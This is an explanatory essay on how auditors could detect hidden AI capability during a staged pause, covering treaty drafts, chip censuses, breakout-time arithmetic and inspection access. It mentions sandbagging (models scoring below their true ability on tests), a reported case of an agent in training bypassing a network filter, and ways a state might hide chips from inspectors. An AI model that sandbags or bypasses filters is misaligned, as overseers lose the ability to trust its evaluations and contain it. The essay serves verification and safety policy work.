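# Auditing a Staged Pause on AI Development for Hidden Capability

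## What a staged pause is and what its audits must show

A staged pause on AI development is a halt or rollback that the parties, the states or companies bound by the pause, carry out in stages. Each stage begins only after a stage audit of the previous one. The main purpose of a stage audit is to find hidden capability, which is a party's remaining ability, unknown to the auditors, to do what the pause forbids. If the audits cannot find it, honest parties give up more with each further stage while a dishonest party keeps what it has.

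A pause can be a freeze or a rollback, and the two are very different to check. In a freeze, nobody gains new capability because the parties stop training stronger models, though they go on using the ones they have. In a rollback, they also give up existing capability, for instance by deleting models. Checking a freeze means looking for forbidden training, and training a leading model is conspicuous because it occupies a great many chips for months, and the chips draw power and give off heat. Checking a rollback also means establishing that a party no longer possesses what it gave up, above all the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

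### Proposals so far

In March 2023, according to Nautilus, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year, *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, suggested a standing arrangement among companies under which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause the work and notify the others, who would also pause related work until adequate precautions were in place. Both proposals dealt with publicly known models, and neither included a way to look for models that a company had kept secret.

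*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed draft, this time for states, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Developers had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025, using about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models,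 so the draft is a freeze, though new models would be limited to less training than some existing ones had. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware that matches the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

An appendix to the draft lays out six stages. In the first, the American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips. The second adds secure lines between officials, advance notice of large training runs and yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems. Those disclosures would cover each system's capabilities, hardware and data centre locations, but not its weights or algorithms. The two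 sides do not negotiate the training ban until the third stage, when they also try out ways of checking how chips are used. The agreement takes effect in the fourth. The fifth is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth is for putting the solutions into practice.

This sequence is more a route to an agreement than a staged pause. Nearly all the restrictions take effect together in stage four, and no audit is required between stages, so stage four can begin even if the disclosures in stage two were dishonest. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it. They acknowledge the problem in another appendix, where they write that each power must be able to verify that the other has declared all its relevant computing, and that without such confidence the arrangement could collapse from suspicion alone. They advise states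 to use their intelligence services to assess each other's chip stocks before the agreement enters into force.

A September 2026 proposal, timed for that month's Trump–Xi summit, sets the limit by breakout time instead of FLOP. Breakout time is how long a party that broke the pause would need to reach a forbidden capability. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The parties would choose the strongest permitted model so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to build AI that improves itself without human help or can enable a biological attack.

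The margin of two to three years is deliberately longer than any government needs to react. Existing models help to build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system goes faster than the fifth before it, and estimates of the remaining time are poor. A planned three years could shrink to one and still be tolerable, but a planned year that shrank to four months might be over before anyone noticed. The pause would also be a rollback, because the parties would have to delete some existing models to get this margin, at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the parties would have to lower either the permitted level of model capability or the permitted number of chips.

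Open-weight models limit how far a pause can reduce capability, because anyone can download their weights and no treaty can delete them. The proposal puts these models six to eight months behind the leading closed models, and puts the leading models one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace. A party that deleted everything more capable than the open models would therefore be about 18 to 32 months from full self-improvement, compared with a target of 24 to 36 months. Since deletion alone may not reach the target, limits on chips have to make up the difference, and auditors have to be right about the chips as well as the models.

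The "hardwired pause" would limit AI training by changing which chips are made. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published it as a working paper in early October 2026. As three of them explain in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models fast but are useless in practice for training. Some of these chips would have one approved model's architecture and weights built into the silicon. Owners would phase out the old chips as the new ones came into use. The authors think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Existing models would stay in service, so the pause would freeze models while shrinking the world's capacity to train new ones.

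Their case for feasibility rests on the supply chain and the scale of frontier training. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print advanced chips, and one German firm, Zeiss, makes the mirrors for them. They concede that nobody may ever detect a single computer training a small model. But to go well beyond the current frontier, an evader would have to divert hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and disguise the work. William Fithian, a statistician and co-author, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

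That argument is good for new chips and very large runs, but weaker for the years in between, when the old training-capable chips still exist and someone has to find and register them. The authors list the need for a sufficiently comprehensive census among their caveats, and Fithian says that the tools for verifying what chips are doing are still in development. His co-author Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, describes a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause provided each can be confident that the other is pausing, so the whole bargain depends on verification.

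### Breakout time in numbers

If a party has to train a forbidden model, its breakout time is roughly the FLOP it needs divided by the FLOP per second it can hide. Suppose an H100 delivers about $5 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second in training, roughly half its theoretical peak at a common level of precision. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored under MIRI's draft, would need about four years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, while a thousand would need 23 days.

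Hidden chips would take longer to match the frontier. On Fithian's figures, Astra took at least 400,000 to 600,000 chip-months to train. A party with 1,000 hidden chips of the same kind would need 33 to 50 years to repeat that, and one with 10,000 would need three to five years. The hardwired pause can therefore tolerate a census that misses a fair number of chips, but MIRI's limit cannot, because it is lower and a smaller hidden stock could exceed it. Both sets of figures assume that training methods do not improve, and each doubling of efficiency would halve the time.

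After a rollback, breakout can be much faster, because a party that has kept a forbidden model only needs to load the file, not train a new one. This takes hours or days, regardless of how much warning the chip limits were meant to guarantee. A promise of two to three years' warning is therefore only as reliable as the auditors' evidence that no copies of the deleted models remain.

### Where things stand in late 2026

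No states have publicly agreed to a staged pause, but companies temporarily stopped some of their own work in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had announced a broader stop for its most capable models after an agent in training bypassed a network filter. These measures were voluntary and partial. The public knows of them because the companies reported them, and a company's announcement that it has halted one kind of training doesn't show how it is using its other chips.

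The United States and China are holding talks on AI, but not on a pause. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying the two sides will use the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The aims he set out did not include limits on training.

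The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The next round of the dialogue itself was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. As of the end of November, it is unclear what, if anything, that round produced. Even if it went as Bessent planned, it would have produced only an exchange of testing practice and an alert line.

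Few observers expect more soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judges that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Trump's remarks are mixed. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes", while VOA reports that he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. In the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous"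 Chinese models.

The two governments are somewhere in the first of MIRI's six stages. Their heads of state have a spoken understanding about one forbidden use, and the incident channel, which is part of the second stage, has come early. The governments have not begun declaring their chips and systems, and any audit would need to start from those declarations.

### Where capability can survive

If a pause exists, there are five places where a party could keep capability it promised to give up. In two of them, capability can survive even if the party is entirely honest.

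The most obvious hidden capability is a kept copy of a model's weights. Inspectors who watch a developer delete a file learn that one copy is gone, but there may be others in backups, on a partner's servers or on a drive that an employee took home. Running a copy also takes far less hardware than training the model did. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the trillion-weight model mentioned above, and MIRI's draft allows 16. Developers do not publish the sizes of their leading models, and some may be larger. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip allowance for a freeze, in which existing models stay legal. In a rollback, the same allowance would let a cheater run a supposedly deleted model, slowly and for few users, without breaking any rule about chips.

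A party can also hide capability in a declared model that scores below its true ability on tests. This is called sandbagging, whether the developer or the model causes it. If auditors use scores to sort models into permitted and forbidden, a sandbagged model ends up on the permitted list, and the party can then run it on declared chips at a monitored site without needing a secret data centre.

A capability can also stay hidden without anyone lying, because nobody has yet drawn it out. What a model can do depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or further training used to get the best performance from it. A model may pass every test at one stage and then, a year later and with better tools, prove able to do what the pause forbids. Something similar can happen after unlearning, which alters a trained model and is meant to remove a particular ability or body of knowledge.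 If a little retraining brings the ability back, unlearning had only suppressed it.

Existing proposals cover unreported chips more fully than any other hiding place. A party can use such chips to train a new model or to run an old one. Fithian is not very worried about them, because a business that buys ten million dollars' worth of computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities to claim large deductions. That reasoning fits companies well, but not a government that wants a secret programme and has no tax bill to reduce. Scher and colleagues nevertheless expect that even classified projects will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

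Finally, the people who trained a deleted model remember how they did it, what failed and which data helped. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with a fixed amount of computing become more capable as algorithms and data improve, so their draft restricts research as well as chips and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check that people obey. Inspectors can't delete what researchers know, so an audit can at most estimate how much that knowledge shortens the breakout time.

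A party gains more from using these places together than from using any one alone. It can't run weights without chips, and if it has chips but neither weights nor know-how, it is far from having a frontier model. Strong auditing of one place can therefore compensate for weak auditing of another. For example, if auditors monitor the chips closely, the party has few places to run an unaccounted-for copy of the weights. The underperforming model is the exception, because the party can run it without hiding weights, chips or know-how.

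### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An auditor needs only one find to prove that a party has hidden something, but to prove that it has hidden nothing, the auditor must search everywhere that matters and explain why nowhere else does. The audit starts with the declaration, a party's own list of its models, chips, sites and relevant staff. Inspectors can check whether the list is correct by examining what is on it, but to check whether it is complete, they have to look for things that are not on it.

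A clean audit is still evidence, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a party is hiding something, and $d$ the probability that the audit would find it if so. Leave aside findings against honest parties. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability that the party is hiding something is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 20 per cent and the audit catches nine cheaters in ten, a clean result lowers the probability of cheating to about 2 per cent. If the audit catches only one in ten, a clean result lowers it to about 18 per cent, which is almost no reassurance.

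Estimating $d$ is difficult. A cheater studies the audit before choosing where to hide, so the relevant figure is the detection rate for the weakest part of the search. If an audit would find 95 per cent of secret data centres but only 10 per cent of secretly kept weights, a party that knows this will keep weights and face a 10 per cent chance of being caught. Auditors also can't learn the rate from past audits alone, because their records don't include the cases they missed. Making the search more sensitive produces more false alarms, and the other side may see any of them as grounds for leaving the pause.

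The same difficulty arises in the modest talks already under way. In a passage from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was in progress if AI agents had got into the other's sensitive infrastructure. A telephone line lets one government say that it meant no harm but gives the other no way to check.

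Fithian says that any discussion of verification has to start with the scale of violation one needs to worry about. For chips, auditors need only show that a party has fewer than some number hidden, and they can use the breakout time to convert that number into months or years of warning. Kept weights allow no such tolerance, because whoever holds one copy can make more. An audit of a freeze can therefore end in an upper limit on hidden chips that a government can act on, but an audit of a rollback has to support the claim that no copies of the weights are left, or else fall back on the limit for chips.

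### An invented example: parties A and B

From here on, we follow one invented pause from start to finish to show how the parts of the auditor's work fit together. A and B are rival states, each with several AI companies under its jurisdiction. Neither trusts the other, but each would rather pause than race if it were sure the other was pausing too. Each state first hands over a declaration, then goes through four stages, with an audit after each.

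| Stage | What A and B do | What the audit must show before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop large training runs | No chips, declared or not, are carrying out a large run under some other name |
| 2 | Move chips to monitored sites | The chips that arrived are all there were, to within a margin too small to matter |
| 3 | Restrict their strongest models | The models can do no more than the tests suggest, and nobody uses them outside the limits |
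| 4 | Delete those models' weights | No usable copy remains anywhere |

The auditors work under managed access, which means they inspect within agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Each party may also call for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a place it suspects.

Stages 1 and 2 are a freeze. The rollback begins in stage 3, which limits what the parties may do with their models, and continues in stage 4, which limits what they may possess. Deletion comes after chip monitoring has begun so that a kept copy has fewer places to run. This order also makes the claims harder to support as the pause goes on, because the earlier ones concern an activity that leaves traces and the later ones concern a file that leaves almost none.

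Up to the end of stage 3, a party that catches the other cheating can recover fairly quickly by lifting its own restrictions and restarting its training runs. After stage 4, if B has deleted its models and A has secretly kept a copy, A can load that copy, but B has to retrain from scratch, even if an audit exposes A. For a model like Astra, retraining takes more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. B therefore has to settle most of its doubts about A in the audit after stage 3, while it can still refuse to delete its models.

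## The opening declaration of models, chips and sites

Before the first stage, A and B each hand over a declaration listing their models, chips and sites, and all later audits start from these lists. Auditors monitor the listed sites, test the listed models and, in stage 4, watch the audited party delete the listed weights. If A leaves a data centre off its list, nobody installs cameras there, and later audits could miss it even if auditors carry them out perfectly.

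*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into tracking new chips, watching known ones and finding undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. They point out that without this search, inspectors see only the computing that a party chooses to show. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, none can reach a hidden site, so in principle the search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins, though any chips it misses will stay outside the system.

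### What the declaration has to list

The essential entries in a declaration for a freeze are how many chips of each type a party has, who owns them, which buildings they are in and how much power those buildings draw. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that organisations declare any groups of thousands of high-end chips they own and what they use them for. They consider a register of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. The declaration of use would include weights, training data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets, so the other side would check them with technology that reveals the result of a test but not the material itself.

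A rollback also needs a list of every model, every checkpoint, and every place that holds a copy of either. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that developers save during training so that they can resume after a fault. A party that listed only the finished model could delete it and keep a checkpoint from the last week of the run, which would be almost as good.

Auditors also need training records that show which chips worked on which model and for how long. They need the names of key staff, from researchers to data centre technicians, because they will want to interview these people.

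Baker and colleagues take the distinction between a correct list and a complete one from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors can test correctness by sampling. If one entry in a hundred is false, a random sample of 300 entries will include at least one false entry with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent. But inspectors cannot sample what A left out. To test completeness, auditors need a second account of what A has, preferably one that A did not write, to compare with the list.

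### Rebuilding the past from records

Party A's own operating records are the easiest second account to get. A wrote these too, but mostly for other purposes and before it had a reason to lie to auditors.

IAEA inspectors worked this way in South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and facilities. The inventory included the enriched uranium from the bombs, but President F. W. de Klerk first revealed the bombs to parliament in March 1993. *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995), by the IAEA officials Adolf von Baeckmann, Gary Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, describes the inspections. The inspectors used old operating records from the pilot enrichment plant to work out how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and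 compared the result with the declared stock. They also audited the records of uranium moving to and from the weapons programme, and spoke to people who had worked in it. They concluded that the plant's output was consistent with the uranium that had gone in, and found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

South Africa wanted the inspectors to believe it and gave them very wide access. Even so, the IAEA concluded only that it had no indication of anything missing, which is weaker than proof that nothing was missing. A party with something to hide would be less helpful and might have forged its logs.

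Auditors of an AI pause could do a similar calculation for chip time. If A has a million H100-equivalents and each delivers $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, they could perform about $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips and training runs, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 4 per cent of that total. Auditors could spot an undeclared run of that size only if A's logs accounted for its chip time to within 4 per cent. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take less than a hundredth of one per cent, too little to stand out among the failed runs and small experiments.

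Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage over AI auditors, because removing uranium from a store leaves less behind, while copying a file of weights leaves the original in place. Records can therefore expose an undeclared training run but are much less help in finding an undeclared copy.

### Counting chips from the factory

The companies that make and sell chips are the best second source for checking what owners declare. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need. Auditors can add up production, subtract the chips that owners have scrapped, and compare the remainder with the declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends this over relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because improved methods may let many scattered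 sites train one model together. It proposes building the first inventory from self-reporting and physical inspections. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and set up cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed.

Appendix D of MIRI's draft agreement would also have governments collect sales records from the previous few years from chip designers, server makers and distributors. International inspectors would check samples. Governments could buy broken chips and certify their destruction. Otherwise a party could write off working chips as scrap, or repair broken ones and use them elsewhere.

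Public researchers have already made some progress on this kind of count. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. The bound is very loose because it assumes that one party secretly owns every untraced chip and runs them all together.

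Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch has located only about 15 per cent of the chips in specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

Chip counts can contain large errors even when nobody is trying to deceive the people counting. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction of about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the estimated world total, because the researchers had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a residual category.

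Smuggling makes the count much less accurate, because the last reliable sales record may name a buyer who no longer has the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is inferred rather than documented.

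Auditors can detect some of this traffic by comparing trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded \$3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only \$0.6 billion in server exports to China. Such a gap suggests that chips have moved, but doesn't show where they are now. The receiving country's government may not know either, in which case even an honest declaration would be incomplete.

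ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including some that its companies rent abroad, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If the American government relied on such an estimate, it could not tell an honest Chinese declaration from one that left out a million chips. To narrow the range, it would need access to Chinese companies' purchase records and to Chinese chip factories, because foreign sellers' records do not cover what those factories make. The country under inspection controls those factories, so inspectors would have to count the chips there in person.

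### Looking for the buildings

Auditors can also look for the buildings that house the chips. Epoch AI finds large data centres on satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, but smaller sites are much harder to find this way. In the table, the visible signs come from Koopmanschap and Barten, the deadlines come from MIRI's draft, and the times are based on $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second for each chip.

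| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | MIRI's deadline for registering clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a surprisingly small building | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | Day 100 |

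Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that auditors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody disguised them. The figure rests largely on one study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres on satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may well do better with their own satellites.

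The estimate changes considerably if sites are disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten say hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot then be ruled out, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity records help with large sites, but many other businesses draw a lot of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, along with 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, the largest of which can draw 500 megawatts. Factories and smelters also use a lot of power. MIRI's drafters suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. Inspectors could feasibly visit every smelter, but not the millions of commercial customers that draw about as much power as a 100-chip container. A party could also avoid the utility's records by generating its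 own electricity.

Some have suggested that a state could hide its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines what it would take to train a leading model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power and cooling are manageable. The site would need 150 to 200 megawatts, well within what submarine cables already carry. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults require someone to unplug or clean a part. A state could install a great many spares, but that would take a lot of money and time.

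Heat sensors would probably miss a running underwater site except in shallow, calm water. The site would be easier to notice while the state was building or repairing it, because few shipyards can make the pressure vessels and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues judge that a cheater would more likely go underground or disguise a factory. Construction is probably also the easier stage to detect on land, where excavation and new power lines are more visible than a finished site. Auditors should therefore examine archived satellite images from the years before the declaration as well as current ones.

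A cheater also does not need one big building. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers can train a large model across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, so they would apply the rules to small sites too. If they are right, a cheater could hide 20,000 chips in two buildings, which a satellite might find, or in 200 containers, which it almost certainly would not. Splitting up the chips would make more work for the cheater, though, who would need 200 locations and people to install and maintain the containers.

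### Asking the people who know

Those people are the third source of evidence, and the only one that works about equally well for chips, models and data. Baker and colleagues list three ways of reaching them: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. All three can begin without new technology. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the staff who build and run the data centres.

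One proposed whistleblower programme would let employees confidentially read parts of their employer's declaration, so they would know if something was missing. They would also meet the auditors in person at regular intervals. If all staff have these meetings, attending one does not single anyone out. The programme could add anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Interviews can expose a secret even when employees want to protect it, because one employee's answer may not match another's. Intelligence agencies can operate without the other party's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Their findings are harder to use, though, because third countries cannot easily check them, and an agency may stay silent rather than expose a source.

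The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a large staff does not guarantee that a hidden programme will be exposed quickly. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons in 1975 but went on developing them, largely through Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian biotechnology organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and the treaty had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western officials suspected a leak from the site, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

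The decisive evidence came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a far larger programme than Western governments had known about. His account led British and American experts to visit Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he recalls that he and his colleagues removed evidence before the visit and kept the experts away from sensitive areas. The experts left suspicious but without a Soviet admission. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Historians dispute some of Alibek's claims, but not that the programme existed or that it stayed largely secret for well over a decade.

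A secret AI project in a closed state could stay hidden in the same way, and it might need far fewer people. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could use a small, vetted and monitored group, and that AI systems may take over more of the engineering. Regular interviews with Biopreparat's staff might have exposed the program sooner, but the Soviet Union would have had to agree to them. The drafters at MIRI are more optimistic about whistleblowers. They rate them as very useful for checking another country's declaration for clusters of every size down to 16 chips, but rate satellites highly only for clusters of more than 10,000 chips. They reason that states would sign such an agreement only if many people were already frightened of AI, and that some of those people would come forward.

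### From a suspicion to a visit

A challenge inspection can settle many of the suspicions that other methods raise, since a large data centre is easy to recognise from inside. But the inspectors need an address, and they must arrive before the party can clear the building. Ten thousand chips and their cooling equipment are hard to move quickly, but a lorry can take away a container of 100 chips.

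Baker and colleagues class inspections and satellite images as supplements because a determined state could evade both. They still think these methods are worthwhile, since evading one tends to involve more people or purchases, which another method may detect. For instance, if a state hires one of the few firms able to build underwater data centres, that firm's employees could report the project.

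The formula from the previous section shows how much this layering could help. If B starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that A is hiding chips, and runs one search that would find them half the time, a clean result lowers the suspicion to 11 per cent. Three such searches, if independent, would together find the chips 87.5 per cent of the time, and three clean results would lower the suspicion to 3 per cent. In practice the searches are not fully independent, because a small, disciplined government project with smuggled chips and its own generators would weaken the evidence from sales records, power data and interviews together. The real figure would therefore lie between 3 and 11 per cent.

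### A million chips, give or take 2 per cent

Suppose A declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, and B's auditors have checked that figure in all these ways and can vouch for it to within 2 per cent. A may be entirely honest, but it could also have 20,000 more chips than it declared, and the auditors would not know. Each chip has a theoretical peak of about $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the share of the peak that training actually achieves, the missing chips would deliver

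$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 8 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP per second.}$$

This is slightly more conservative than the rate per chip in the earlier breakout figures. Even so, the 20,000 chips would pass $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about 35 hours. They would reach about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days and would need about two years to match Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

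| Census error | Chips that could be missing | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | FLOP in 90 days | Time to $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 6 days | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 8 years |
| 2% | 20,000 | 35 hours | $6 \times 10^{25}$ | 2 years |
| 5% | 50,000 | 14 hours | $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ | 9½ months |
| 10% | 100,000 | 7 hours | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | 5 months |

An error of 5 per cent, the size of Epoch's correction in April, would cut the warning time for a Grok 4-sized run from two years to less than ten months.

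How accurate the census must be depends mostly on what the pause forbids. If B wants a year's warning of a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, it can tolerate about 40,000 missing chips, or 4 per cent of A's declaration. That accuracy looks achievable with good access to sales records and sites. For the same warning of a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, B can tolerate only about 80 missing chips in a million. No census will be that accurate, and five people who each kept the 16 chips that MIRI's draft allows would together have 80. Enforcing a limit that low would have to depend on informants, restrictions on research and the difficulty of combining scattered chips.

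All these times are for training a new model. If A has also kept a forbidden model, such as the trillion-weight one from the earlier example, it could immediately run about 1,500 copies of it on 20,000 chips.

Better algorithms shorten training times even if the number of hidden chips stays the same. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, it would halve three times in two years. A model that needed $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at the start of the pause would then need about $6 \times 10^{25}$, and A's 20,000 missing chips could train it in 90 days instead of two years. Training would take about seven months at the slow end of the range and less than four weeks at the fast end. Progress might slow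 during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but nobody has measured by how much.

Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't hold a fixed limit for ever, and that its purpose is to allow time to prepare defences. A 2 per cent error that B could accept on the first day would therefore be too large two years later. To keep two years' warning at the eight-month rate, B's auditors would by then have to reduce the possible number of missing chips from 20,000 to 2,500, a quarter of one per cent of what A declared.

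## What auditors may enter, see and report

Once A hands over its declaration, the auditors can check only what A lets them reach. So before stage 1, A and B have to agree on which machines, files and people the auditors may reach and what they may report.

### From queries to staff messages

The table compares the main kinds of access with the hiding places described earlier. In each row, auditors also have the access listed in the rows above it.

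| Access | What auditors may find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Abilities that a declared model shows on ordinary tests | Sandbagging, abilities that need better elicitation, everything off the list |
| Internal activations | Some sandbagging | Abilities nobody has drawn out yet, everything off the list |
| Weights | A swap of one model for another | Other copies of the same weights |
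| Fine-tuning | More sandbagging, and unlearning that only suppressed an ability | Abilities beyond today's methods, everything off the list |
| Training records | Undeclared checkpoints, and large undeclared runs on declared chips | Kept copies, unreported chips |
| Staff messages and interviews | Kept copies, unreported chips and know-how, if somebody mentions them | Whatever only a few disciplined people know |

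Auditors with only query access send prompts through an interface that the developer runs, as a customer would. If a model answers badly, they can't tell from the answer whether it lacks the ability or is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The developer could also route their questions to a different model. Queries become more informative if auditors can read the model's written reasoning and switch off the safety filters, since a blocked answer may look like ignorance.

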